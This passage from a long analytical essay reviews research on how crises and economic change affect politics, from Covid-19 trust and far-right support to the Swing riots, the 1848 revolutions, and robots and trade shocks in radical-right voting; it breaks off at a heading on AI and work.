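In *Political trust during the Covid-19 pandemic*, Dominik Schraff (2021) objects that infections were accelerating when the lockdowns began. Bol and his co-authors had allowed for a steady trend over time, which cannot capture accelerating growth. Suppose trust rises by 1 point in the first week of March, 2 in the second and 4 in the third, when a lockdown starts. A straight line through the first two weeks predicts a rise of 1.5 points in the third, so the other 2.5 look like an effect of the lockdown even if it had none. When Schraff fitted a more flexible trend to a Dutch survey from March 2020,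 the lockdown effect disappeared, but trust still rose with infections.

Other evidence supports him. *Fear and the COVID-19 rally round the flag* (2023) followed the same Dutch people from just before the first lockdown until October 2020 and found that trust rose more among those who were more afraid of infection. A study that Bol and his co-authors cite found that the dominant party in Bavaria did better in the March 2020 local elections where there were more confirmed cases. The Dutch results may not hold in Spain or Italy, where the restrictions were much harsher, and a voter can be frightened of infection and also impressed by the government. But fear seems to explain at least part of the rise.

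Trust did not keep rising with infections, however. In England, only 28% of people trusted the government to control the virus around New Year 2021, when cases were at their highest for the survey period, compared with 44% in late March, when cases were at their lowest (*Public trust in the Government to control the spread of COVID-19*). By then people had had most of a year to judge how ministers were handling the pandemic, and could blame the government for a new wave.

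Some voters also turned to cautious candidates who were not in office. In *Flight to Safety*, Bisbee and Honig (2021) estimate that the outbreak shifted 7 to 15 percentage points of the vote in the 2020 Democratic presidential primaries from Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator who promised a political revolution, to Joe Biden, a former vice-president. Biden's support was already rising for other reasons in early March, so they compared counties where cases had appeared before the vote with counties that had voted earlier or had no cases yet. Some of these counties shared a television market across a state border, so their residents had seen much the same campaign.

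That estimate is fragile. In a replication also titled *Flight to Safety*, Malmberg and Scates (2023) applied a newer version of difference-in-differences to whole television markets. The effect still favoured Biden but was no longer statistically significant, though the test was weak because it had only 40 markets. They have more confidence in Bisbee and Honig's other American result, that anti-establishment candidates did worse in House of Representatives primaries where there were more cases. That result held when they added missing candidates, but it comes from candidates backed by the Tea Party, a right-wing movement. There was no clear effect for left-wing challengers, though the original data included only eight.

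### The far right in opposition

In *Victims of the Pandemic?*, Wondreys and Mudde compared far-right parties across the European Union and rejected the conclusion of many commentators in 2020 that the pandemic had exposed far-right governments as incompetent and would ruin far-right opposition parties. They argue that the commentators generalised from one or two leaders, above all Trump, who was the exception. The parties also demanded different things. Vox in Spain attacked lockdowns as too strict, while the Italian Lega first played down the virus and then complained that the government was not strict enough. Le Pen made both complaints about the French government at different times.

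The political scientist Brett Meyer rated how aggressively radical-right parties in nine west European countries attacked their governments in the first weeks of the pandemic. The attacks were fiercer where the virus had killed more people, but Meyer thinks party strategy explains the difference better. The Finns Party and the Sweden Democrats held back because they wanted mainstream parties to accept them as coalition partners. Geert Wilders had largely given up on entering government, so he had less to lose by attacking. By the summer all the parties were criticising their governments for restricting freedom too much and doing too little for small businesses.

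Radical-right parties' losses were brief. By the end of October 2020, their support in the eight countries that the Tony Blair Institute studied was only about 1 point below its February level, and the main governing parties had kept about 2 points of their gain.

Chatham House's *Why the Pandemic and Populism Still Work Together* (2020) called the Dutch election of March 2021 the first big test for Europe. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's party came first again with 22% of the vote. Wilders' party lost three seats, but Forum for Democracy, which held rallies against the lockdown, rose from two seats to eight, and a new party that had split from it won three. The radical right as a whole rose from 22 seats to 28, so the election went well for both it and the governing party. Counting only Wilders' seats would wrongly suggest that the radical right lost support.

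In Germany, the AfD first demanded tighter controls on the virus, but by late April 2020 it was calling for an end to the lockdown, and it went on to oppose almost every government measure. Its share of the vote fell from 12.6% in 2017 to 10.3% in 2021. Bayerlein and Metten (2022), in *The Impact of COVID-19 on the Support for the German AfD*, used weekly surveys to find out why opposing the government had not gained the party support as it had during the refugee crisis. AfD supporters mostly agreed about immigration, but they were more divided over masks and lockdowns than supporters of any other party. Those who approved of the government's measures were more likely to stop supporting the AfD.

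Bayerlein and Metten also found that the AfD did worse in the west German regions that the pandemic had hit hardest than in other regions. This is roughly the opposite of what the first view predicts. The party's other troubles, including financial scandals and infighting, were national, so they cannot easily explain a difference between regions. A crisis seems to help a radical-right party only if its voters agree about who or what to blame. In 2015 the AfD could blame refugees and the chancellor who had let them in, but in 2020 many of its own supporters wanted the state to protect them from the virus.

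Support for populists of all kinds fell further during 2021. *The Great Reset* (2022), by Roberto Foa and colleagues at the University of Cambridge, drew on surveys of more than half a million people. Approval of populist leaders fell by an average of 10 percentage points between the spring of 2020 and the end of 2021. In Europe, the share of people who intended to vote for a populist party fell by 11 points to 27%. This fall was much larger than in the Tony Blair Institute's polls, probably in part because the Cambridge figure includes parties outside the radical right, such as Italy's Five Star Movement, which had lost much of its support while in government.

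Foa and his co-authors also found that people had become less committed to democracy. The share of Europeans who thought experts should make decisions according to what they considered best for the country rose by 14 points to 62%. In the United States, the share who called democracy a bad way to run the country rose from about 10% in late 2019 to 26% two years later. These findings are compatible with the rise in satisfaction that Bol and his co-authors found, because people can be pleased with their elected government and still come to care less about whether their leaders are elected.

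### The far right in office

Hungary's government declared a state of emergency on 11 March 2020. On 30 March the Fidesz majority in parliament let Orbán rule by decree, with no end date. He gave up these powers in June after criticism from abroad, but a new law let the government declare a medical emergency without parliament's approval, which it did immediately.

Several of the Hungarian government's measures did more to weaken the opposition than to stop the virus. The government cut the tax revenue of local councils, including Budapest, which the opposition had won in 2019. It halved state funding for political parties, which hurt Fidesz far less than its rivals. It also made spreading false information about the pandemic a crime punishable by up to five years in prison.

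Support for Fidesz rose slightly in the spring of 2020 and then fell, by as much as 10 points according to some pollsters. In January 2021 the united opposition overtook it in the polls, and that spring Hungary had the highest death rate from COVID-19 in the world. Yet Fidesz won the election of April 2022 with 54% of the vote and kept its two-thirds majority. By then Russia had invaded Ukraine, and Orbán campaigned on keeping Hungary out of the war. In May his government declared a new emergency because of the war.

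Orbán had been weakening courts and independent media for a decade before the pandemic, which gave him further means of doing so while he was losing support. This can be explained by the actions of elites but not by the rally effect.

In *Autocratization Turns Viral* (2021), the V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg reported that most democracies acted responsibly in their response to the pandemic, but that 9 committed major violations of democratic standards and 23 committed moderate ones. Among autocracies, 55 committed major or moderate violations. The violations included emergency measures without a time limit, discrimination and restrictions on the media. A later study by researchers who had built the index of violations found no sign that countries with more violations had fewer deaths, so the violations do not seem to have been necessary.

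Trump's approval rating in Gallup's polls rose only from 44% to 49% in March 2020, a smaller rally than most European leaders got. He kept playing down the virus, and Democratic governors contradicted him from the start, which fits Brody's explanation of rallies.

*The COVID-19 pandemic and the 2020 US presidential election* (2021), by Leonardo Baccini, Abel Brodeur and Stephen Weymouth, estimates that the virus reduced Trump's vote. Counties with more cases may differ from others in many ways, so the researchers used the share of workers in meat-processing plants, where the virus spread easily, as an instrumental variable. Trump's support fell more from its 2016 level in counties with more cases. Their calculation suggests he would probably have won if there had been 5% fewer cases.

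The effect sounds large mostly because the election was close. Fewer than 43,000 votes in Arizona, Georgia and Wisconsin separated Trump from a tie in the electoral college. He won more than 74 million votes, and the political scientist Kenneth Roberts doubts that Trump's handling of the pandemic decided the result. The method also assumes that meat-packing counties did not turn against Trump for any other reason, and it does not measure the effect of anything that reached voters everywhere, such as televised briefings and relief payments.

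### The far-right gains after 2021

Radical-right parties won some of their best results after the emergency had passed, and the far right's share of the European vote rose by 5 percentage points between 2022 and 2025. Some people attribute this to the pandemic, arguing that lockdowns and vaccine rules destroyed trust and that this later won votes for extremists.

In Germany, average trust in political institutions rose from 2.37 to 2.55 on a four-point scale in the first year of the pandemic and then declined considerably, according to the University of Oldenburg's *How the Covid-19 pandemic has affected political trust*. In *The Political Scar of Epidemics* (2020), Cevat Giray Aksoy, Barry Eichengreen and Orkun Saka used surveys from about 140 countries and found that people who had lived through an epidemic between the ages of 18 and 25 had less confidence in governments and elections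 for the rest of their lives. If COVID-19 has the same effect, the loss of trust will be strongest among people who were that age during the pandemic and will last for decades.

If anger at the restrictions had caused the later gains, the parties that did most to oppose the restrictions should have done well. The table compares each party known mainly for opposing them with the largest radical-right party in its country.

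| Country | Party known for opposing restrictions | Largest radical-right party |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Forum for Democracy: 5.0% (2021), 2.2% (2023) | Party for Freedom: 10.8% (2021), 23.5% (2023) |
| Germany | dieBasis: 1.4% (2021), 0.2% (2025) | AfD: 10.3% (2021), 20.8% (2025) |
| Austria | MFG: 6.2% (regional, 2021), 0.4% (2024) | Freedom Party: 16.2% (2019), 28.8% (2024) |

The smaller parties lost most of their voters once the restrictions ended, and the larger ones grew while campaigning mainly on immigration and the cost of living. But some people angered by the lockdowns probably moved from the small parties to the large ones. This is most plausible in Austria, the only EU country to pass a law making vaccination compulsory for all adults. The Freedom Party fought that law, and in 2023 it secured a coalition agreement in Lower Austria that included a fund for people who had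 paid fines under the COVID rules.

The timing of the far right's gains suggests that other causes mattered more than the pandemic. The AfD polled at about 10% in the spring of 2022, after two years of restrictions, and passed 20% during 2023, when nearly all restrictions had ended. In between, energy prices soared and asylum applications rose. EU countries received about a million first-time applications in 2023, two and a half times as many as in 2020. In Sweden, which never had a national lockdown, the Sweden Democrats still rose from 17.5% of the vote in 2018 to 20.5% in 2022.

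Much of the increase also fits the earlier trend. Between 2015 and 2022 the far right's share grew by 1.1 points a year, and at that rate it would have gained another 3.3 points by 2025. It gained 5, and inflation could account for some of the remaining 1.7 points. Prices in the euro area rose by 8.4% in 2022, about 6 points more than the European Commission had forecast the previous autumn. Federle and colleagues estimate that an inflation surprise of that size adds about 1 point to the combined vote of extremist and populist parties. These figures are rough, but they make a large delayed effect of lockdowns unlikely across Europe as a whole.

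The pandemic may have helped the far right in two indirect ways that did not depend on anger at lockdowns. First, broken supply chains and government spending contributed to the inflation that followed, although the war in Ukraine did too. Second, in Italy, almost every large party joined Mario Draghi's unity government in February 2021 to manage the pandemic and the recovery. Giorgia Meloni's radical-right Brothers of Italy stayed out and became the main opposition. It won 26% of the vote in 2022, up from 4% in 2018, and many of its new voters came from the Lega, which had joined the government.

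### Influenza and the Nazi vote

The longest proposed delay concerns the influenza pandemic of 1918 to 1920. In *Pandemics Change Cities* (2020), Kristian Blickle, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, found that German cities with more influenza deaths spent less per inhabitant in the following decade, especially on services for the young, and gave extremist parties a larger share of the vote in 1932 and 1933. The link was with votes for the Nazis, not the Communists, and remained after he allowed for wages, regional unemployment, city spending and the population lost in the war.

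Blickle suggests that the pandemic changed society in lasting ways, perhaps by increasing hostility to foreigners and minorities. The link was stronger in places where people had blamed Jews for medieval plagues, but that evidence relies on the kind of historical record that Voigtländer and Voth and their critics disagree about.

Germany went through hyperinflation, a banking crisis and austerity in the more than ten years between the influenza deaths and the Nazi votes. Influenza may also have killed more people in cities that were already unhealthy, hungry or badly run, and those conditions could themselves have turned voters to the Nazis. Blickle tried to rule this out with an instrumental variable, but he presents the result as a correlation and its explanation as a conjecture. Even if influenza had an effect, any resentment it left did little for the Nazis until the Depression, since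 they were still a fringe party in 1928, eight years after the pandemic ended.

### Which views survive

COVID-19 killed millions of people and shut down much of the world economy, yet the far-right vote did not rise overall in the pandemic's first two years. This refutes the idea that any sufficiently frightening crisis strengthens extremists. The rally view correctly predicted the first six months in most of Europe, but it could not have predicted that Trump would gain so little or that Fidesz would recover after Hungary had the highest COVID-19 death rate in the world. The slow-change view fits the far right's return to its earlier path but does not explain why its growth then sped up.

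The pandemic is much weaker evidence about the political effects of financial crashes, because governments prevented much of the economic damage a crash causes. They paid the wages of idle workers, lent to firms and let borrowers postpone repayments, and no wave of bank failures followed. Most households in rich countries avoided the kind of loss that turned Hungarians who had borrowed in Swiss francs to Jobbik. If governments had left people to bear the cost of the lockdowns themselves, the far right might have gained support much sooner.

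## Unrest during past industrial and economic transitions

During the pandemic, most countries became poorer for a year or two, and governments covered many people's losses. Industrialization instead made European countries richer over several decades, but workers who lost their livelihoods usually got little help. If rapid change destabilizes politics by itself, a country could face serious unrest even while its economy is growing.

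### Why growth might cause unrest

In the early 1960s many American officials believed that economic growth would make poor countries stable and keep them from turning communist. The economist Mancur Olson (1963) disagreed in *Rapid Growth as a Destabilizing Force*, arguing that fast economic change causes instability whether incomes are rising or falling. The American Interest (2006) describes the article as a courageous dissent from the consensus, widely read and much criticized.

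Growth creates losers, who can even be a majority, because new methods ruin people who depend on the old ones. Suppose ten households each earn 100. Two of them set up factories and rise to 240, while the other eight fall to 80. Total income has grown by 12%, but eight of the households are poorer. Like Hoffer, Olson thought that the newly poor resent their poverty more than people who have always been poor. He expected trouble from the newly rich too, since a manufacturer with a fortune but no political influence has a reason to want a different political system. Growth also draws people away from the villages and families that tied them to the old order.

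Olson conceded that even if every period of rapid growth had been unstable, something else might have caused the instability. Russia, for example, industrialized quickly before the revolutions of 1917, but it was also losing a war. Olson's theory would be doubtful if fast-growing countries were at least as stable as similar countries that grew slowly.

In *Political Order in Changing Societies* (1968), the political scientist Samuel Huntington put more weight on institutions. Schools, newspapers and cities teach people to want things that the economy cannot yet supply. If they have little chance of getting ahead through work, they turn to politics. Parties, parliaments and courts may be too weak to handle their demands, in which case people riot or the army takes over. Huntington summarised this last step as a ratio:

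political instability = political participation ÷ political institutionalization

He had no units for either quantity, so the formula only illustrates the argument. Cases where participation surged under weak institutions and politics stayed calm would count against the argument. But researchers have to judge how strong the institutions are before the crisis, because otherwise they can call any institution weak because it collapsed.

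In *Toward a Theory of Revolution* (1962), James Davies, another political scientist, argued that revolutions tend to follow a long period of improvement that suddenly reverses. If incomes have grown by 3% a year for two decades, people expect another 3%, so a 10% fall leaves them about 13% short of what they expected. After two decades of stagnation, the same fall leaves them only 10% short. Davies's main cases were an 1842 rebellion in Rhode Island, the Russian Revolution and the Egyptian revolution of 1952. Because all three were uprisings, they cannot show how often such reversals pass without one, or whether they lead to revolution more often than other slumps do, as his theory requires. The United States, which boomed in the 1920s and kept its democracy through the slump of the 1930s, is one case against the theory.

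### Wages in industrial Britain

Britain industrialized first, and its workers seem to have waited a long time to benefit. *Engels' pause* (Allen, 2009) reports that output per worker rose by 46% between 1780 and 1840, while real wages rose by only 12%, with no increase between 1800 and 1830. The share of national income going to profits rose from 20% in the late eighteenth century to over 40% in the middle of the nineteenth. Between 1840 and 1900, real wages grew faster than output per worker.

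These figures are disputed. *Slow Real Wage Growth during the Industrial Revolution* (Crafts, 2020) recalculates growth in output per worker and compares several wage estimates.

| Change from 1780 to 1840 | Estimate |
|---|---|
| Output per worker, Allen's figure | 46% |
| Output per worker, corrected by Crafts | 39% |
| Real wages, Charles Feinstein | 12% |
| Real wages, with Allen's own cost-of-living index | 18% |
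| Real wages, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf | 35% |
| Real wages, Gregory Clark | 46.5% |

The gap between growth in output per worker and growth in real wages disappears with the most optimistic wage series. Crafts does not think that series is better, but he still finds a much smaller gap than in Allen's headline figures. By his estimates, labour's share of national income hardly changed, and profits grew mostly at the expense of landowners' rents. The price of British manufactures fell faster than the cost of living, so employers' wage bills could keep pace with the value of output even though wages bought workers little more food.

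None of these estimates show the average worker becoming poorer over the whole period. The losers Olson described were in particular trades and places. Handloom weavers' earnings, for example, fell by more than half between 1805 and 1830.

### Luddites and Swing rioters

The Luddites, who named themselves after a mythical Ned Ludd, broke machines in the English Midlands and North between 1811 and 1816. Nottinghamshire knitters had used frames for two centuries, and they attacked employers who made shoddy stockings on them or cut pay. In Yorkshire, the croppers who finished woollen cloth faced machines that could replace them. War with France had also cut exports, and bad harvests had made bread expensive. Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime in 1812, the government sent thousands of soldiers, and the authorities hanged 17 men at York in January 1813.

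A larger wave of riots began in Kent in August 1830 and grew to more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Farm labourers burned haystacks, smashed threshing machines and sent threatening letters signed "Captain Swing". Threshing, which separates grain from its husks, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income, and a horse-powered machine let each worker thresh about five times as much.

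In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested how far the machines caused the riots. They located machines using farm surveys and advertisements in 60 regional newspapers, and matched them with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. Riots broke out in 26.1% of the parishes with a known machine and 13.6% of the others.

That comparison could understate the machines' effect if farmers avoided buying them where they feared trouble, or overstate it if machines spread in places that were restless for other reasons. Caprettini and Voth therefore used soil as an instrumental variable. Early machines were profitable only for wheat, which British farmers preferred to grow on light soils rather than heavy clay. Clay parishes therefore had fewer machines for a reason largely unrelated to their labourers' discontent. They resembled other parishes in population density, occupations, poor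 relief and earlier unrest.

A parish entirely on heavy soil had 0.034 fewer recorded machines and 0.218 fewer riots than a comparable parish with no heavy soil. Dividing the difference in riots by the difference in machines gives about 6.4 extra riots per machine.

The estimate of 6.4 riots per machine is too large to take literally, although the finding that machines caused many of the riots is more secure than any exact figure. The average parish had 0.062 recorded machines, so 6.4 riots per machine would mean 0.40 riots per parish, when there were only 0.31. The margin of error is wide, and at its lower end the machines would account for about two-thirds of the riots. Incomplete records also inflate the effect per machine, because each recorded machine represents several real ones. Rioters attacked threshers in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes had appeared in the advertisements.

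The link between machines and riots was about three times as strong in parishes far from manufacturing towns as in parishes near them, probably because labourers near a town could look for other work. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed more of the common land on which poor families kept animals. These are simple correlations, since the soil method does not work well in smaller samples, but they suggest that losing a job is more likely to lead to unrest when people have no other way to support themselves.

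Soldiers put down the riots, and courts sentenced 252 people to death, though most escaped execution. The riots may still have slowed mechanization. An earlier version of *Rage Against the Machines* reports that technology adoption and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas, but the published abstract omits this result.

### The Reform Act of 1832

The riots may also have helped more people get the vote. At most 3% of the English population could vote in 1830, and several growing industrial cities had no members of parliament. Earl Grey, the Whig leader who became prime minister that November, told the House of Lords that he wanted reform "to prevent the necessity of revolution". His bill passed its crucial first vote in the Commons in March 1831 by 302 to 301. He then called an election that was in effect a referendum on the bill.

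Aidt and Franck (2015), in *Democratization under the Threat of Revolution*, counted the riots within 10 km of each of the 244 English constituencies. The Whigs and their Radical allies won 43% of English seats in 1830 and 57% in 1831. In constituencies with more than one riot nearby, their share was about 14 percentage points higher than in similar constituencies with one or none. That would explain roughly three-quarters of the national gain. The riots did not predict the 1830 result, which came before most of them, so it is less likely that these places had always favoured reform.

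Aidt and Franck think voters feared an alliance between rioters and middle-class radicals, and hoped to prevent it by giving the middle class the vote. The Reform Act of 1832 roughly doubled the electorate, to between 4% and 6% of the population, but gave nothing to the farm labourers who had rioted.

In *What Motivates an Oligarchic Elite to Democratize?*, the same researchers, Aidt and Franck, reach a different conclusion about the members of parliament who passed the bill by one vote. They find that petitions and peaceful meetings influenced that vote more than fear of revolution did. Violence in the cities had some effect, but rural riots had none. The two results are compatible because most members did not live in their constituencies, especially the small rural ones, so burning haystacks probably frightened local voters more than the politicians who represented them. Many members also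 stood to gain or lose from the redistribution of seats, which affected how they voted.

The riots don't explain why the Whigs wanted reform either, since Grey and others had supported it for years. Aidt and Franck believe parliament would have been reformed eventually without the riots, but not in 1832. The bill also had to get past the House of Lords, which gave way only after another political crisis and urban unrest in May 1832.

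British governments had responded differently to earlier unrest. After the Peterloo massacre of 1819, in which cavalry killed more than a dozen people at a reform meeting in Manchester, parliament restricted public meetings and the radical press. The Tory government of 1819 opposed reform, while the Whig government of 1831 favoured it, so the outcome depended on who held office as well as on the unrest. Aidt, Leon and colleagues report in *The threat of revolution can play a pivotal role in spurring democratisation* that credible threats of revolution also led to democratic reforms elsewhere in Europe and in Africa. But such a threat can lead to reform only if the people in power expect concessions to be safer than repression.

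### Food prices and the revolutions of 1848

Potato blight and poor grain harvests made food scarce across much of Europe between 1845 and 1847. Revolutions followed in Sicily, France, the German and Italian states and the Austrian Empire in early 1848. In *Economic Crises and the European Revolutions of 1848* (2001), Helge Berger and Mark Spoerer compared 27 countries and found that revolutions were more likely where grain prices had jumped more. They conclude that immediate hardship, and the fear of it, triggered the revolutions, whereas many historians had emphasised radical ideas and long-term social problems.

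Food prices had fallen by early 1848, after a better harvest, so the timing of that year's revolutions is hard to explain by economics alone. Berger and Spoerer respond that the food crisis also caused an industrial slump. Families who spent most of their income on bread stopped buying cloth and other goods, and workers in those trades lost their jobs.

Politics better explains why so many revolutions broke out within weeks of each other. Kurt Weyland argues that when the French king fell in February, people elsewhere hastily concluded that their own rulers would fall as easily. Ireland suffered the worst famine in Europe but had only a small, quickly defeated rising. Belgium also had food shortages, and its government prevented unrest partly by extending the vote. Hardship may have made revolution possible in many places, while news from Paris and each government's response determined where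 it happened.

The revolutions of 1848 had mixed results. Denmark moved from absolute monarchy to a constitution in 1849. France gave all adult men the vote, and in December 1848 about three-quarters of those who voted chose Louis-Napoléon Bonaparte as president. He appealed to people who wanted order after the army crushed a workers' uprising in Paris that June. In 1851 he seized power in a coup and became an authoritarian ruler.

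### Eastern Europe after communism

The collapse of communism tested all three theories at once. Between 1989 and the mid-1990s, officially recorded output fell by roughly a tenth to a quarter in most of central Europe, by more than a third in the Baltic states and by about 40% in Russia. These figures overstate the losses somewhat, because statisticians missed many new private firms and some of the lost output was goods nobody wanted. Still, millions of people lost secure jobs. Expectations had soared in 1989, new parties were only months old, and a few people became very rich.

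Yet democracy survived in Poland, Hungary, the Czech Republic, Slovenia and the Baltic states. One warning sign came in Poland's 1990 presidential election, when Stanisław Tymiński, an almost unknown businessman who had returned from abroad, won 23% of the first-round vote and eliminated the prime minister, before losing heavily to Lech Wałęsa in the runoff. But angry voters mostly replaced one mainstream government with another. In Poland in 1993 and Hungary in 1994, they voted for former communists who had become social democrats and who kept both elections and market reforms.

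Political scientists have suggested several reasons for this patience. Béla Greskovits pointed out that eastern Europe had fewer young, desperately poor people in its cities than Latin America, and that people could protest by voting or get by in the informal economy. Pieter Vanhuysse argued that Poland and Hungary defused protest by moving many workers into early retirement or onto disability pensions, which gave them an income and separated them from colleagues who might have gone on strike. The prospect of joining the European Union also gave politicians a reason to respect democratic rules.

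Political outcomes were worse further east and south than in central Europe. Russian president Boris Yeltsin ordered tanks to fire on the parliament building in October 1993, and two months later the party of the ultranationalist Vladimir Zhirinovsky won 23% of the party-list vote. Belarus elected Alexander Lukashenko in 1994 and soon ceased to be a democracy. Yugoslavia broke up in wars. Output often fell further in these countries than in central Europe, but they also had weaker prospects of joining the EU and, in several cases, unresolved conflicts over territory. Because the two groups differed in so many ways, nobody can say how much of the political contrast was due to the economy.

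### Transitions that passed quietly

Historians write more about riots than about quiet years. Suppose 100 industries or countries go through rapid change and 10 of them have serious unrest. If researchers study 9 of these 10 but only 9 of the 90 quiet ones, half of the cases they study will involve unrest, although the true rate is 10%.

The Swing study avoids this problem at the parish level, since 86% of its parishes had no riots. But it covers the largest wave of unrest in English history, so it cannot show how often new machines lead to riots. Caprettini and Voth call unrest caused by technological unemployment rare so far. They explain that threshing machines were unusually provocative because they spread fast, removed the main winter income of the largest group of workers in most counties, and created few skilled jobs. When American telephone companies automated their exchanges between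 the wars, they eliminated one of the most common jobs for young women, and there was no comparable revolt.

A fairer test of Olson's theory includes countries whether or not they had unrest. *What Makes Democracies Endure?* (1996), by Adam Przeworski and three co-authors, followed 135 countries between 1950 and 1990. They rejected Olson and Huntington's view that rapid growth endangers democracy. Democracies were more likely to survive when their economies were growing and more likely to collapse when incomes fell. This is strong evidence about whether democracies survive, but it leaves open whether rapid growth causes less serious political trouble. A country that had years of riots, or where a fifth of voters chose an extremist party, still counts as a surviving democracy if its elections continued.

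## Automation, trade shocks and AI at work

Researchers can test whether workers who have lost out to industrial robots or Chinese imports since the 1990s turn to the radical right, because these workers can vote, unlike the farm labourers who smashed threshing machines in 1830. Robots and imports spread gradually, but they are the closest precedents for what AI might do to office workers.

### Industrial robots in western Europe

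A study that looked only at people's current jobs would miss many workers harmed by robots. If a car worker loses his job to a robot and becomes a restaurant cleaner, his new occupation looks safe from automation. In *We Were the Robots*, Anelli, Colantone and Stanig (2019) therefore estimated the job each person would probably have had before most of the robots arrived.

They used employment data from the early 1990s to predict how likely someone of a given age, sex, education and region was to work in each occupation. They multiplied each probability by a score for how easily machines could do that work, and added up the results to get the person's vulnerability. Suppose a man would have had a 50% chance of being a machine operator (score 0.9), a 30% chance of being a clerk (0.6) and a 20% chance of being a carer (0.1). His vulnerability would be 0.45 + 0.18 + 0.02 = 0.65. They then multiplied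 vulnerability by the recent growth in the number of robots in the person's country. If the number of robots had grown by 20% in two years, this man's exposure would be 0.13.

Firms buy more robots when business is good, which is also when voters may be happier with mainstream parties, so a simple comparison could understate the effect. The researchers therefore used the growth of robots in other European countries as an instrumental variable. That growth reflects improvements in the technology and should not depend on domestic politics, although economic booms often cross borders.

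Radical-right parties won an average of 5.7% of the vote in the districts studied, and their share was 1.8 percentage points higher where regional exposure was one standard deviation higher. Among about 98,000 survey respondents, a one-standard-deviation increase in individual exposure raised the probability of voting for the radical right by 2.8 points when the exposure scores came from experts, and by 1.3 points when they came from workers' own views of how technology affects jobs. The researchers later published the individual results for 13 countries as *Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (2021). Bocconi University, where they work, reports a 3.5-point gap in that version between people at the 25th and 75th percentiles of exposure.

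In the individual estimates, exposure depends partly on sex and education, and men with little schooling may favour the radical right for reasons unrelated to robots. When Anelli and colleagues compared people with similar values in the same occupational class, the effect shrank by about a quarter. The regional estimate avoids this problem because it depends on which industries a region had before robots arrived.

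Exposed voters did not move to the left, even though other research finds that people whose jobs are at risk want more redistribution. The mainstream left and the liberal right both lost support. Anelli and his co-authors suggest that voters did not turn left because unions have weakened and people no longer believe governments can afford to compensate them. Voters may also blame immigrants for job losses caused by technology. In one experiment they cite, participants chose to lay off more immigrants when the layoffs were due to new technology than when they were due to a general restructuring.

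### Robots and the 2016 American election

Frey, Berger and Chen (2018), in *Political machinery*, asked whether robots helped Donald Trump win the presidency. They measured the exposure of 3,108 counties by how much robot use grew between 2011 and 2015 in the industries where local people worked. More exposed counties shifted further towards the Republicans between 2012 and 2016. The link remained among counties in the same state after controlling for education, race, manufacturing and Chinese imports, but the estimated shift fell from 2.0 to 0.5 percentage points per unit of exposure.

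Using each area's 1980 industry mix as an instrumental variable raised the estimate to 1.3 points. A second instrument, based on robots in European factories, gave 6.8 points, but the margin of error is too wide for that estimate to be informative.

The researchers then calculated how Trump would have done if the growth in robots had been 95% smaller. The table shows his lead over Hillary Clinton in three states, in percentage points. The last column repeats the calculation with the smaller estimate of 0.5.

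| State | Actual lead | Fewer robots (estimate of 1.3) | Fewer robots (estimate of 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.22 | −3.75 | −1.4 |
| Wisconsin | 0.76 | −0.26 | 0.3 |
| Pennsylvania | 0.72 | −0.01 | 0.4 |

Under the larger estimate, Clinton would have won all three states and the presidency, but she needed Pennsylvania, where she would have led by only 0.01 percentage points. Under the smaller estimate, she would have gained only Michigan, and Trump would still have won. The evidence that robots gained Trump some votes is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they decided the election.

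### Chinese imports

China's share of the world's manufacturing exports rose from 4.8% in 2000 to 15.1% in 2010, and American regions that made competing goods lost many factory jobs. In *Importing Political Polarization?*, Autor, Dorn and colleagues (2020) studied how these regions voted. They isolated the import growth caused by changes in China, such as rising productivity, rather than by changes in American demand, and compared congressional districts at the 75th and 25th percentiles of exposure.

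Between 2002 and 2016, the probability of electing a conservative Republican rose 13 points more in the more exposed district. Most of the corresponding losses were among moderate Democrats. The researchers classified legislators by the politics of their campaign donors, so "conservative" here means to the right of the typical Republican member in 2002, a much milder position than rejecting democracy.

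Conservative Republicans gained in districts where most people of voting age were non-Hispanic whites. In other districts, the same difference in exposure made liberal Democrats 21.5 points more likely to win, with almost all of that gain coming from moderate Democrats. Republicans gained overall because there are far more white-majority districts. Autor and his co-authors suggest that voters turned to politicians they saw as defending their own group, either because groups were competing for scarcer public money or because hardship had strengthened their racial and ethnic identities.

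Autor and colleagues call their evidence strong but not definitive. The estimate for conservative Republicans falls just short of significance at the 5% level, and splitting the data by race increases the risk of a chance finding. The Republican vote share also hardly changed in exposed districts. The party seems to have won more seats because it gained in close races.

The shift towards Republicans in Congress appeared only in 2010, when most of the surge in imports was over. Perhaps years of local decline affected votes only because of the recession after 2008. That would fit Margalit's description of the financial crisis as a trigger.

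### Fear of decline and the ordinary winners

Unlike these studies, *The Declining Middle*, by the political scientist Thomas Kurer, followed the same workers over time as their jobs came under threat, using repeated surveys from Germany, Switzerland and Britain. It focused on routine factory and office jobs, which computers and machines have been replacing. People who stayed in these shrinking occupations were drawn to conservative and right-wing populist parties, while those who lost such a job were more likely to respond with economic demands.

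Workers who leave an occupation differ from those who stay, so Kurer gave more weight to people whose career path was unusual for someone with their characteristics. If similar workers had a 20% chance of leaving, a worker who left would count as five people and one who stayed as 1.25. This makes the two groups comparable, provided the surveys recorded everything that affected both career paths and votes.

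According to Kurer, support for right-wing populist parties faded once people left routine work, whether they ended up better or worse off. He concluded in an early version of the paper that the loss of middle-skill jobs need not help these parties in the long run, because the number of people afraid of losing such jobs eventually falls. That looks doubtful as a forecast of the far right's total vote, which has kept growing, but the far right now has many sources of support besides routine workers.

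Anelli and colleagues' results are consistent with Kurer's. Among people with the same exposure to robots and similar values, production workers were about 3 points more likely than the unemployed to vote for the radical right. Georgiadou and colleagues' results for unemployed voters are also consistent with Kurer's.

Status is relative, so people can lose it without becoming poorer. If a machinist's pay rises by 5% while most other people's rises by 15%, he can buy more than before but has moved down the income ranking. *Who Is Left Behind* measures people's position in this ranking separately from their finances, and concludes that a fall in rank is the main economic source of radical-right support.

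Technology also benefits some workers. Gallego, Kurer and Schöll's *Neither Left Behind nor Superstar* combined British surveys from 1997 to 2017 with data on how much each industry invested in computers and software. Workers with moderate or high levels of education earned more as their industries digitalized. They also became more likely to vote, and to support the Conservatives or whichever party was in government. These workers are a large group, and their satisfaction may be one reason decades of automation have not hurt established parties more.

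### Which workers AI has affected so far

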